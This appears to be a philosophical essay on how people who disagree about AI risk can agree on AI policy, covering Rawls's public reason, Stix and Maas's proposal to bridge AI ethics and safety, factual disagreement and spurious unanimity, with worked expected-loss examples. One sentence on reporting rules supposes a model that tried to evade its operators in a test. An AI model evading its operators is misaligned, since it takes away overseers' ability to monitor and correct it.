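The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials, such as who may vote and what basic rights citizens have, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, he allowed citizens and legislators to vote according to their comprehensive doctrines. A deadline for reporting AI incidents is one of those other questions, so Rawls did not intend his theory for laws like it.

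Rawls lists the use of nuclear weapons among the issues that would remain controversial in a society with a shared conception of justice. He also says that when institutions are just, people can often reach a working consensus because their interests coincide. He would therefore not have objected in principle to an AI law supported mainly out of self-interest, as long as the institutions themselves had firmer support.

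Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate basic justice from ordinary legislation, because almost every law affects people's rights or resources at least indirectly. A rule against racial bias in AI lending bears on equal opportunity, and a ban on publishing dangerous test results restricts speech. But the length of a reporting form or the size of a research grant is hard to treat as a question of basic justice.

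For most AI policy, Rawls offers a test by analogy. Suppose the alarmed party, the sceptic and the advocate have together passed a law that makes developers disclose their safety practices. If the advocate then won a large majority, the law would probably survive, perhaps with new questions about discrimination. If the sceptic won instead, they would keep the law if they thought the public had a right to know what companies are selling. But if they had accepted disclosure only to prevent something stricter, such as a licensing scheme, they would have no reason to keep it once that threat had passed.

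In Rawls's example, a church that became dominant would be tempted to abolish toleration. The alarmed party raises a different problem, because if it became dominant it would keep the disclosure law and then add licences or a halt to development. Its support for disclosure would therefore pass the test. But if the sceptic had agreed to disclosure on the understanding that the law would go no further, that understanding was only a modus vivendi. A party's vote for the bill does not show whether it would stop there, or whether it would keep the law at all, so its opponents have to judge from how it has acted when it had the power to choose.

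## The proposal to build AI policy on agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that two groups of AI experts deliberately make incompletely theorized agreements. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, while those in AI safety mostly study how people might lose control of more capable systems. Stix and Maas describe this as a loose division between near-term and long-term concerns. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström considers those labels misleading, because many leading experts think AI could become powerful enough to threaten human control this decade.

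Stix and Maas argue as follows:

- Experts influence policy more when they present a united front than when they quarrel in public.
- The dispute over near-term and long-term concerns will not end soon.
- Governments need AI policy urgently, because the approaches they choose now will become hard to change.
- Some policies serve the aims of both groups.
- Both groups should therefore suspend the dispute when they work on those policies.

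The policies they suggest include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and measures against disinformation. They also suggest restricting systems that covertly steer people's behaviour. People with near-term concerns might support this because companies already manipulate their customers, while those with long-term concerns might fear that a future government could use such systems to impose its values permanently.

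Stix and Maas also say that people exaggerate the disagreements between the two groups. This is in tension with the claim that the dispute will last, since people can often clear up an exaggerated disagreement by talking. They answer that the groups can cooperate either way. They admit that others may reject their judgement that AI policy is urgent, and a sceptic who thinks governments can safely wait has less reason to accept the proposal.

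### The historical cases

Stix and Maas support their claim about unity with three cases from the history of technology policy. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers disagreed over whether machines could one day build objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea, debated it in print in 2003 with Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought it impossible. Stix and Maas say that the media caricatured the field, and that its researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

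But the quarrel did not stop the field from getting money. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, cites work by Cynthia Selin showing that mainstream researchers sought attention and funding for near-term nanotechnology at the expense of the long-term kind. The mainstream researchers may therefore have done better by distancing themselves from the long-term minority than by cooperating with it.

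In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Some people feared new infectious diseases, while others worried about the ethics of reshaping life. This case fits the proposal better, because the scientists agreed on laboratory safety measures without settling the wider questions. The organizers had kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. But the scientists had paused some of their own experiments and wanted to resume them, so they had a strong common interest in agreeing. Most AI ethics and AI safety researchers have no such interest, and they cannot set rules for the companies that build frontier models.

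The third case is arms control. In the 1950s and 1960s a group of scientists and strategists came to oppose systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, because they thought such defences would push the other side to build more missiles. They persuaded American officials, kept in touch with Soviet scientists and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. This is good evidence that a united group can influence policy, although other experts, such as the physicist Edward Teller, publicly supported missile defence. But the group also shared a theory of deterrence, so their success is little evidence of what people who agree on a policy for different reasons can achieve.

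Three chosen examples cannot show how often unity makes a difference. A fair test would also include united experts whom governments ignored and divided experts who got their way. Stix and Maas say only that division may have hurt nanotechnology, and that the AI policy community is too young for anyone to measure the effect there.

### How far apart the two fields are

Later research confirms that researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both, so many researchers have some familiarity with each.

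Open conflict is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers and checked a sample by hand. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, they classed 32 as confrontational and 59 as attempts to work on shared problems while acknowledging disagreements. The other 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict. They note that their data may miss what people say on social media and online forums, where the quarrels may be worse. But if researchers in the two fields ignore each other more often than they fight, policymakers may more often hear two unrelated sets of requests than see experts argue.

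### Three admitted weaknesses

Stix and Maas admit that the agreements they propose could break unexpectedly. People who have never discussed their reasons may not know which new question will divide them. Suppose safety researchers and ethics researchers both support independent audits, and an auditor finds that criminals could misuse a model that anyone can download. The safety researchers might want to restrict future releases of this kind. The ethics researchers might reply that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of the technology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify central control as a major point of disagreement in work that engages with both fields.

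The second weakness is that an agreement is a stopgap and may end a useful debate too early. Two groups might settle on policy X when further discussion would have led both to prefer policy Y. Little is lost if discussion would not have changed anyone's mind, and the adversarial collaboration on AI risk gives some reason to expect that it wouldn't. But the Asterisk essay came from two groups that found much of their common ground only by looking for disagreements.

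Stix and Maas also worry that the groups might agree on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, instead of a concrete measure, such as certification based on specified tests. They call this the worst of both worlds, because people would stop debating their principles and still have no policy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises a similar worry about using Rawls's overlapping consensus to choose the values that AI systems themselves should follow. Gabriel thinks talk of such a consensus may be premature, partly because people who endorse "fairness" for AI disagree about what it requires.

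### Related proposals

Baum argued for cooperation three years before Stix and Maas, without using Sunstein's idea. Baum calls the two groups presentists and futurists, and thinks both should care more about another division, between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. If presentists persuade more of their colleagues to consider society, futurists gain too, because those colleagues may still hold that attitude when more powerful systems arrive. A government that hires AI specialists to deal with current systems will also be better prepared for later ones. Baum's example from technical research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidental harm. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, said that people in both groups praised it.

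Baum's proposal relies on a shared value, that AI should benefit society, but this agreement is abstract and leaves its applications open. Baum recognizes that people can draw opposite priorities from the same value. The belief that all lives matter equally leads some people to fight racial bias in today's AI and others to focus on future generations, because those could contain many more people. The three kinds of work that Baum thinks both groups can agree on are therefore more useful than the shared value.

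Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns have many connections, and Stix and Maas took up their call for cooperation.

By 2024 the case for cooperation had become more openly political. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) warned that technology companies and investors were gaining influence in Washington while supporters of regulation attacked one another. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had made little progress. A manifesto popular among investors listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies.

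Arnold and Toner thought that both groups could support six aims for their own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents
- disclosure by developers
- clear rules on liability for harm

Several of their suggestions are specific enough to avoid the problem of vague principles. For example, the US government could require outside certification for some of the AI systems it buys. Their liability proposal is vaguer. They say both groups agree that developers should pay for damage caused by "unreasonably risky or harmful" AI, but a court would have to decide which risks are unreasonable. They also say that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington but give no example, so they add little to the historical evidence for unity.

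Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants experts to agree on more than a list of measures. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, organize a standing working group, debates and surveys. These would help develop scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on accumulated evidence. Experts could try to agree on which tests of AI models are trustworthy, or on how lawmakers should decide which models a law covers. Bommasani excludes from the effort questions that depend more on ideology, such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

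Agreement of this kind would give people shared reasons, at least about the evidence. But part of Bommasani's answer to the objection that AI researchers are too divided resembles Stix and Maas's proposal. People who disagree about whether near-term or long-term risks matter more can still agree to improve how they measure AI systems. They can also agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For instance, experts broadly agree that the question about models anyone can download is how much risk this openness adds, although they disagree about the amount.

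Bommasani takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Its authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, record dissent, and use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty. Critics say that its search for consensus favours expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A report limited to what nearly everyone accepted could be useful on test methods but still omit the main reason people alarmed about AI want tests.

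### The objection from AI ethics

The most common objection is that the two groups compete for attention and money. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford called the worry about superintelligent machines "a distraction" from the discrimination that AI may already be making worse. Roytburg and Miller describe a broader complaint about deferred justice, that people whom AI harms today must wait while researchers work on catastrophes that may never happen. AI safety researchers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics can be too general for an engineer to apply.

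Other critics object to joint work because it lends credibility to claims they think are false. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Anyone who believes this has reason to avoid a joint campaign even if it has no other drawbacks, since the public might take their participation as a sign that the danger is real. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop republished in part, the linguist Emily Bender also objects to talk of a "schism", because the word implies that the two groups were once a single community.

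Critics applied the objection about credibility to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. The letter asked AI developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It cited a 2021 paper known as *Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described the dangers of language models. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four responded that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell says the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted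 priorities that benefited the institute's supporters.

Not all critics on this side dismiss long-term risks. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that their organization, AlgorithmWatch, takes these risks seriously. They object to extreme claims about superintelligence, both hopeful and fearful, because they think such claims weaken the analysis governments rely on.

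The reply about attention and money is partly empirical. Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, points out that attention to one field can raise interest in AI's effects on society more generally, which may benefit the other field too. An early study by Erich Grunewald found that AI ethics received considerably more attention and resources after existential risk became prominent in 2023, although other events that year may explain the increase. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides stronger evidence from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

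These results are evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of risk. They do not show what happens when a research budget or a legislator's time is limited, and spending more of it on one concern may well leave less for another.

The objection about credibility affects joint campaigns more than agreement on a measure. Sunstein's idea requires only that people support the same measure, whereas Stix and Maas also want them to appear united. Gebru and her co-authors refused to support the letter, but their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by her research institute, DAIR, called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They could argue for a disclosure law in a separate submission to lawmakers without mentioning extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views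 on AI Aren’t Binary*, would like people to go further and say publicly when they agree with the other side. A critic could do that for a particular measure without endorsing the forecasts behind it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer a little evidence that such agreement is realistic. Among the AI ethics papers they studied, 7 of the 26 that confronted AI safety discussed public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 that tried to bridge the fields. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers can reject the safety field's view of AI and still care about oversight.

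Another way to cooperate is to justify shared measures only by present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that attention to present problems could unite several groups and reduce long-term risks too. Baum also thinks it often makes sense to emphasize near-term AI, because policymakers are more interested in it. This approach would satisfy critics who do not want to endorse predictions of catastrophe, but safety researchers would have to keep quiet about their main reason for wanting the measures. A reporting rule justified only by present harms might not cover a model that tried to evade its operators in a test but hurt nobody.

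## Whether the idea carries over from moral to factual disagreement

Stix and Maas applied an idea about moral disagreement to a dispute that is largely about facts. The alarmed party and the sceptic from the earlier example both think a catastrophe would be terrible, but disagree about whether it is 20% or 2% likely.

People can agree on a measure while disagreeing about facts, and Sunstein's examples include such cases. Among the judges who might have voted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, he mentions some who thought that restrictions on abortion would save few fetuses, which is a prediction about what a law would do. The justification for leaving disagreements alone may not carry over to factual ones so easily, because judges may show respect by not challenging one another's deepest convictions, and this reason applies less obviously to forecasts.

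### Disagreements that depend on a fact

Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, describes a society divided into Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and Deniers, who firmly reject it. The two groups disagree about policy only because they disagree about this claim. They have argued for a long time and shared their evidence, and each has an explanation of how the other can seem rational and still be badly mistaken. Kappel calls this a fact-dependent policy disagreement. People who assign different credences to a claim also count as disagreeing about it.

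One of Kappel's real-world examples is genetically modified food. In a 2010 survey, 59% of respondents in the European Union disagreed that it was safe for their own and their family's health, although Kappel says no regulator or scientific study had documented a risk.

The alarmed party and the sceptic disagree in this way over the precaution that costs 10 units, but both want the one that costs 1 unit. Kappel notes that a fact can decide the matter for one person and be irrelevant to someone with different values, such as the advocate. Most real disputes mix the two kinds of disagreement.

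### The case for settling the facts instead

The argument against extending Sunstein's and Rawls's ideas to factual disputes has three premises:

- Evidence can settle factual disputes, so people do not need a way around them.
- Respect for people does not require anyone to set aside their factual errors.
- The right policy depends on the true probability of harm, whatever people believe it to be.

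Evidence can settle many factual disagreements. People who disagree about how to treat an illness can ask a doctor, while there is no comparable expert on whether a religion is true. But Kappel's Affirmers and Deniers cannot settle their dispute this way, because each group rejects experts who side with the other. Voting on the facts has a similar problem. A majority is a reliable guide only if voters are, on average, more likely than not to be right, and the losers will deny that they were. Experts also disagree about AI risk. LeCun and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, so a legislator who decides to trust computer scientists still has to choose between them.

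The philosopher Harry Brighouse supports the premise about respect. He holds that a government that must stay neutral among its citizens' moral views may still appeal sincerely to controversial empirical claims. People may feel disrespected when the state assumes their moral views are false, because those views are part of who they are. Brighouse thinks that revising an empirical belief doesn't change a person's identity in the same way.

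Liberals who defend public reason mostly have religion and ideals of life in mind, as the quotations collected in Lister's *Public Reason and Moral Compromise* (2007) illustrate. Lister thinks a dispute about supply and demand does not raise the moral problem that public reason is meant to solve. Someone who has changed careers to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably find it harder to revise their estimate of the risk than their view of supply and demand, but most people have no such stake in the question.

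Sunstein's exception for demonstrable errors of fact also supports the premise about respect. A legislator need not seek common ground with someone who thinks that humans type chatbots' replies. But nobody can demonstrate that a 2% or 20% estimate of AI risk is wrong, so the exception applies to little of the AI dispute.

The premise about the true probability is harder to answer. If the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, the precaution that costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100 lowers the expected loss, including its own cost, from 20 to 10. If the true chance is 2%, it raises the expected loss from 2 to 10. Suppose the parties compromise on a weaker precaution that costs 5 and prevents the catastrophe half the time. The expected loss is then 15 if the chance is 20%, and 6 if the chance is 2%. Whichever party is right, another policy would have been better, since the full precaution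 has a lower expected loss at 20% and no precaution has a lower one at 2%.

The compromise does protect them against the larger mistakes. It is at most 5 units worse than the best policy, whereas doing nothing could be 10 units worse and taking the full precaution could be 8. So people who cannot find out who is right have a reason to compromise on a factual question. That reason disappears once they can find out, which is an important difference from a compromise over values.

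### Rawls's rule about science

Rawls gave a rule for which factual claims citizens may use when they justify basic laws to one another. They may appeal to generally accepted beliefs, common sense, and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Tyndal 2019, *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims*).

Philosophers disagree about who has to find the conclusions uncontroversial. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* defends the view that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the relevant experts, working in well-functioning scientific institutions, agree on it, even if members of the public dispute it. Andrew Reid, whose argument Tyndal examines, thinks citizens must also have reason to defer to the experts, which they can check by looking at the experts' credentials and at how the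 experts reached agreement.

These two views could give different answers about vaccines or climate change, but under either one, no estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe qualifies, because experts' estimates differ too widely. A legislator who opposes a testing bill because she thinks the danger is negligible therefore relies on a disputed claim just as much as one who supports it because she thinks the danger is grave. However, Rawls's rule does not cover ordinary legislation, so it would not stop either legislator from citing an estimate in a debate on most AI bills. Tyndal points out that the problem is more pressing for philosophers who also apply public reason to ordinary laws.

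A more permissive standard would require people to share ways of evaluating reasons, but not the reasons themselves. Badano and Bonotti (2019), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, defend this standard and think Rawls largely accepted it, since he wrote that unanimity "is not to be expected". In an example they discuss from Vallier, arguments from climate science meet the standard because people accept its scientific method, even though scientists dispute the models that produce specific predictions.

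Some claims about AI would meet this standard. The sceptic and the alarmed party can both accept a well-run experiment on what a model can do, even if they draw different conclusions from it. A forecast that people will lose control of AI by 2100 is less likely to qualify, because researchers also disagree about how to make such forecasts. Some extrapolate trends, some survey experts, and some rely on theoretical arguments about how a very capable system would behave. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the qualities scientists look for in a theory, and accepted that scientists may weigh these qualities differently. Accuracy is the hardest of the five to check for a forecast about an event that has never happened.

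### The case for treating factual disagreement like moral disagreement

Other philosophers think the state owes citizens a justification for the factual as well as the moral claims behind its laws. One of their arguments is that people cannot fully separate facts from values. Christianity, for example, depends partly on the historical claim that Jesus rose from the dead. Dan Kahan and others have studied cultural cognition, the tendency to accept or reject information depending on whether it fits one's values. In the United States, a person's view of climate change has become a sign of their political group, much like their view of gun rights.

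This argument has some force for AI, but less than for climate change. Meredith Whittaker's description of existential risk as a ghost story suggests that a forecast can come to signal which camp someone is in. But Koçak and colleagues traced few of the root disagreements about existential risk to values.

Another argument is that a law needs factual premises as much as moral ones. For centuries the popes based their claim to rule western Europe partly on a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave them that right. The claim required a moral premise, that people should respect ancient decrees, and a factual one, that Constantine had issued this decree. The political philosophers Kogelmann and Stich argue that both kinds of premise should therefore meet the same standards of justification. They are especially concerned with government agencies, whose decisions often depend on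 science and can affect people more directly than a constitution does.

AI rules clearly depend on factual premises that need justification. If a regulator fines a company for releasing a model without a test, the fine depends on a judgement that such models may be dangerous, and the company can reasonably ask what supports that judgement. But this does not show that factual and moral premises need the same kind of justification. Scholars eventually proved that the decree of Constantine was an eighth-century forgery, and the popes' argument based on it failed without anyone having to change their mind about whether decrees should be respected.

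The last argument is that citizens differ in whom they trust. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks conservatives who reject the expert view of climate change reason no worse than liberals who accept it, because both defer to people they consider knowledgeable and well disposed towards them. Liberals, in his view, are luckier in whom they trust. Rawls thought that reasonable people reach different conclusions because evidence is complex and their experiences differ. If so, people with mistaken factual beliefs may still be reasonable citizens to whom the state owes a justification. This does not mean the state must adopt their beliefs or teach them in schools.

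This argument is stronger for AI than for climate change. Philosophers who call climate deniers unreasonable say the deniers ignore overwhelming evidence and a scientific consensus. Neither charge fits people who are alarmed about AI risk or people who are sceptical of it, since both can name distinguished researchers who agree with them, and much of the evidence that would settle the matter does not yet exist.

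### Retreating to shared ground

Kogelmann and Stich conclude that people who reasonably disagree about science should retreat to shared ground, as they would in a reasonable disagreement about values. For AI, that ground might include the claims that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and that an authority cannot respond to incidents it never hears about. These claims support disclosure and incident reporting, but not a halt to development, because the case for a halt depends on a disputed probability.

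Kappel thinks this procedure could be disastrous. If Affirmers and Deniers of climate change set aside everything they disagree about, they have to choose a climate policy without considering whether people are changing the climate. The facts they agree on may have little to do with that question, so there is no reason to expect their choice to be correct. The alarmed party could say the same about an AI policy that ignores the chance of catastrophe. This is a serious objection to treating shared ground as the limit of what a government may do, but a weaker one to a disclosure law whose supporters remain free to ask for more.

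Kappel also considers letting each side rank the options and choosing the one that stands highest on both lists. In his example of a couple planning a holiday, the husband prefers Denmark to Italy and Italy to Poland, and his wife has the opposite order, so they go to Italy. This resembles an incompletely theorized agreement because neither needs to know why the other would accept Italy. But the method gives no answer when there are only two options and the couple rank them in opposite orders.

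A legislature choosing among AI laws usually has a middle option. Someone alarmed about AI's dangers might prefer licensing to disclosure and disclosure to no law, while a sceptic has the opposite order, so disclosure is a possible compromise. A regulator who must either allow or forbid the release of one model may not have a middle option. The regulator would then have to act on some view of how dangerous the model is, and the agreement that produced the law may not supply one.

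*Strong political liberalism* objects to any use of incompletely theorized agreement to make decisions. It demands agreement on the public reasons for a decision and on the other premises that justify it, so that people can always identify and contest the reason for a law. For a law based on the chance of catastrophe, those premises would include an estimate of that chance, and hardly any such law could pass today. Companies would continue under the existing rules, which is roughly what the sceptic wanted. As Kappel says of climate policy, a decision to impose no limits also needs a justification when people dispute the facts.

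### Whether people who disagree should move towards each other

If two people are equally knowledgeable about AI and disagree, perhaps they should revise their estimates before they look for a compromise on policy. Philosophers call this the problem of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are roughly equally able to assess it.

In *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, Edenberg (2025) explains the two main views of how people should respond to disagreement. On the conciliatory view, each person should become less confident. In the usual example, two sober people who are good at arithmetic calculate the tip on a restaurant bill and get different totals, so both should doubt their answers. On the steadfast view, a person with good reasons for a belief may remain just as confident in it. Its defenders prefer harder examples, such as a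 disagreement about how men and women should divide work between them.

Forecasts of AI risk partly resemble both examples. Like the bill, they have a right answer, but people reach them by weighing many considerations that they cannot fully explain to one another. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration behaved more like steadfast believers. After long discussion, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptical group's.

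Compromising on the probability would not necessarily settle the policy either. Suppose the alarmed party and the sceptic decide to average their estimates of 20% and 2%. The ordinary average is 11%, which gives an expected loss of 11 units and justifies a precaution that costs 10. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 6.3%, which gives an expected loss of about 6.3 units and does not justify the precaution. Forecasters use both averages, so the parties would need to agree on one before they knew which policy it would justify.

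Edenberg thinks political liberals, who follow Rawls in justifying basic laws by public reasons, should not take a side between the conciliatory and steadfast views of peer disagreement. They want laws that people can accept without first agreeing on a disputed philosophy, and the theory of peer disagreement is disputed. A citizen who has become less confident in their beliefs because peers disagree and one who has not can both accept public reason, each with their own explanation.

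Edenberg also points out that fellow citizens are often not epistemic peers. They have different evidence and different skills, and people tend to think those who share their politics are better informed. If only the objections of epistemic peers counted, a majority could dismiss its opponents by declaring them ignorant. She proposes that citizens treat one another as civic peers, who deserve a justification because they are free and equal and willing to cooperate on fair terms. She adds that differences in knowledge can be valuable. For example, people who have gone hungry know things about welfare policy that most elected officials do not.

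Both observations apply to AI. Employees of a developer may have used a model that nobody outside the company has seen, so an outside critic is not their peer. Someone wrongly turned down by a lender's AI system knows something those employees may not. These differences in knowledge don't reduce anyone's claim to a say in the law.

Edenberg's advice is sensible for a theory of how citizens should treat one another, but some officials cannot follow it in their work. An agency that has to compare a rule's costs and benefits needs a probability, or at least a range. It can let citizens believe what they like, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each group of experts.

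### Three disputes about AI risk

How far Sunstein's idea applies depends on what would end the dispute. Suppose two parties disagree about whether a new model would help novices make a biological weapon. Researchers could have some novices attempt harmless versions of the difficult steps with the model's help and others without it, and might have an answer within a year. The objection to leaving facts aside is strong here because the right policy depends on something the parties can learn fairly soon. A temporary rule makes sense while they wait, but a permanent compromise does not. They should also agree beforehand on which results would lead to which restrictions, since the losing side may otherwise find fault with the experiment.

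A dispute about whether people will permanently lose control of AI this century is different, because a catastrophe would settle it too late and even many years without one would be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks the adversarial collaboration's two estimates of the risk by 2100, 20% and 0.12%, are equally likely to be correct, and spreads the risk evenly over 75 years. If the concerned group's 20% estimate is correct, any decade has about a 97% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore raise this person's credence in the sceptical estimate from 50% to only about 51%.

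Other evidence, such as how models behave as they become more capable, could change people's minds sooner. But legislators have to act before anyone knows the answer, much as they do when citizens disagree about religion. Sunstein's approach fits this dispute well, although one side may be disastrously wrong.

Some disputes that seem to be about probability are really about values. Kappel notes that people may present a disagreement as factual because it helps their case, and may even sincerely misunderstand what they disagree about. Suppose an opponent of licensing says that the chance of catastrophe is only 1%. A supporter can ask whether the opponent would accept licensing if the chance were 10%. If the answer is still no, because the opponent thinks governments should never decide who may do research, the objection doesn't depend on the probability. People with different values may also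 use the word "catastrophe" differently, with one person counting very large financial losses and another counting only mass death. More research on the probability would not resolve either dispute. But the opponent of licensing might accept a law that requires companies to report incidents and lets researchers work without permission.

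## Unanimity that rests on cancelling disagreements

People sometimes support the same measure because they expect opposite results from it. Suppose two parties vote for mandatory tests of AI models. One hopes the tests will lead to restrictions, the other hopes they will show that restrictions are unnecessary, and both are confident of getting the result they want. One of them will get the opposite.

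Economists usually treat unanimous support as a strong reason to adopt a measure. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that people can share a preference without sharing the reasons for it.

Mongin imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and techniques that their old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience, because they think the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organization willing to pay for it should not count this unanimity as a reason to do so.

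He argues that a preference is not a reason in itself, since it may reflect only a taste or overlook important consequences. An outsider who wants to respect people's judgement must therefore look at their reasons, and here those reasons conflict. The outsider may still decide to build the bridge, but only by siding with one of the groups.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and defines the term broadly enough to include any case where people share a preference but not their reasons. Many of Sunstein's agreements would then be spurious. But the objection is much weaker when people's reasons differ but don't conflict. People who want to protect endangered species for nature's sake and people who hope those species will yield new medicines can both get what they want from the same law. The two groups in the bridge example can't, because each hopes for the outcome the other fears. Later writers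 mostly use the term for cases like the bridge, where differences in belief and differences in values cancel out.

### A bet on test results

Suppose the party that wants AI restricted thinks there is an 80% chance that tests will lead to restriction. The party that wants AI cleared puts that chance at 20%, and the chance of clearance at 80%. Each party gains 10 units if the tests lead to the outcome it wants, loses 10 if they do not, and pays 1 unit towards the tests. Without tests, neither party gains or loses anything. Each party expects a net gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 units, so both support the tests.

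| Result | Party that wants restriction | Party that wants clearance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests lead to restriction | +9 | −11 | −2 |
| Tests clear AI | −11 | +9 | −2 |

The two parties together lose 2 units whatever the tests find. Their agreement is a bet in which each gives up something for the chance to gain at the other's expense.

The problem remains even without adding up gains and losses to different people, which some might say makes no sense. Let *p* be the probability that the tests lead to restriction. The party that wants restriction expects a gain of 20*p* − 11, which is positive only if *p* is above 55%. The other party expects a gain of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%, so no single probability would make the tests worthwhile for both.

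The example counts only what each party stands to gain or lose from the verdict. Real tests can also help people make better decisions, and if both parties benefited enough from that, their agreement would no longer be a pure bet.

People can agree on a procedure in the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes voters who disagree about an amendment. Each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view, so both support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. A bill to let an expert panel decide on AI licences could likewise win unanimous support if each side expected the experts to share its view.

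### Agreement that holds across estimates

The alarmed party thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance. Suppose that a light rule, like the cheap precaution in the earlier example, costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous, while a strict rule costs 50 and averts a loss of 500. Each rule is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of danger above the rule's cost divided by the loss it averts, which is 1% for the light rule and 10% for the strict one.

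The alarmed party expects a net benefit of 19 units from the light rule and 50 from the strict one. The sceptic expects a net benefit of 1 from the light rule and a net loss of 40 from the strict one. They therefore agree on the light rule but not on the strict one. If a legislature could adopt only one of the two, the strict rule would be better at any credence above 12.25%, because it costs 49 units more and averts 400 more.

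The parties disagree widely about probability both in this example and in the bet. But here they want to avoid the same catastrophe, and the light rule would be worthwhile for both of them whichever had the better estimate. Someone with a credence below 1% would oppose even the light rule, and so would the sceptic if their credence fell by a little more than half.

### When society should defer to unanimity

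*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates spurious unanimity with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A gentleman who thinks his probability of winning is *q* prefers to fight if *q* − 5(1 − *q*) is greater than 0, that is, if *q* is above about 83%. Both agree to the duel because each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. The paper concludes that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though it does not conclude that society should stop them.

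They propose that society defer to unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that, if people and society all maximize expected value, this restricted principle holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of individual values and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

The restriction also solves a technical problem. Mongin and others showed that when people disagree about probabilities, a society that follows the full Pareto principle and chooses as consistently as a rational individual generally has to let one person dictate its values or its probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) shows that a similar problem arises even when people are unsure of their own estimates. Suppose the alarmed party finds 20% most plausible and the sceptic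 2%, but both consider 8% possible. In Nakamura's model, a society that follows the full principle would still have to ignore one of them, because no estimate is the most plausible for both.

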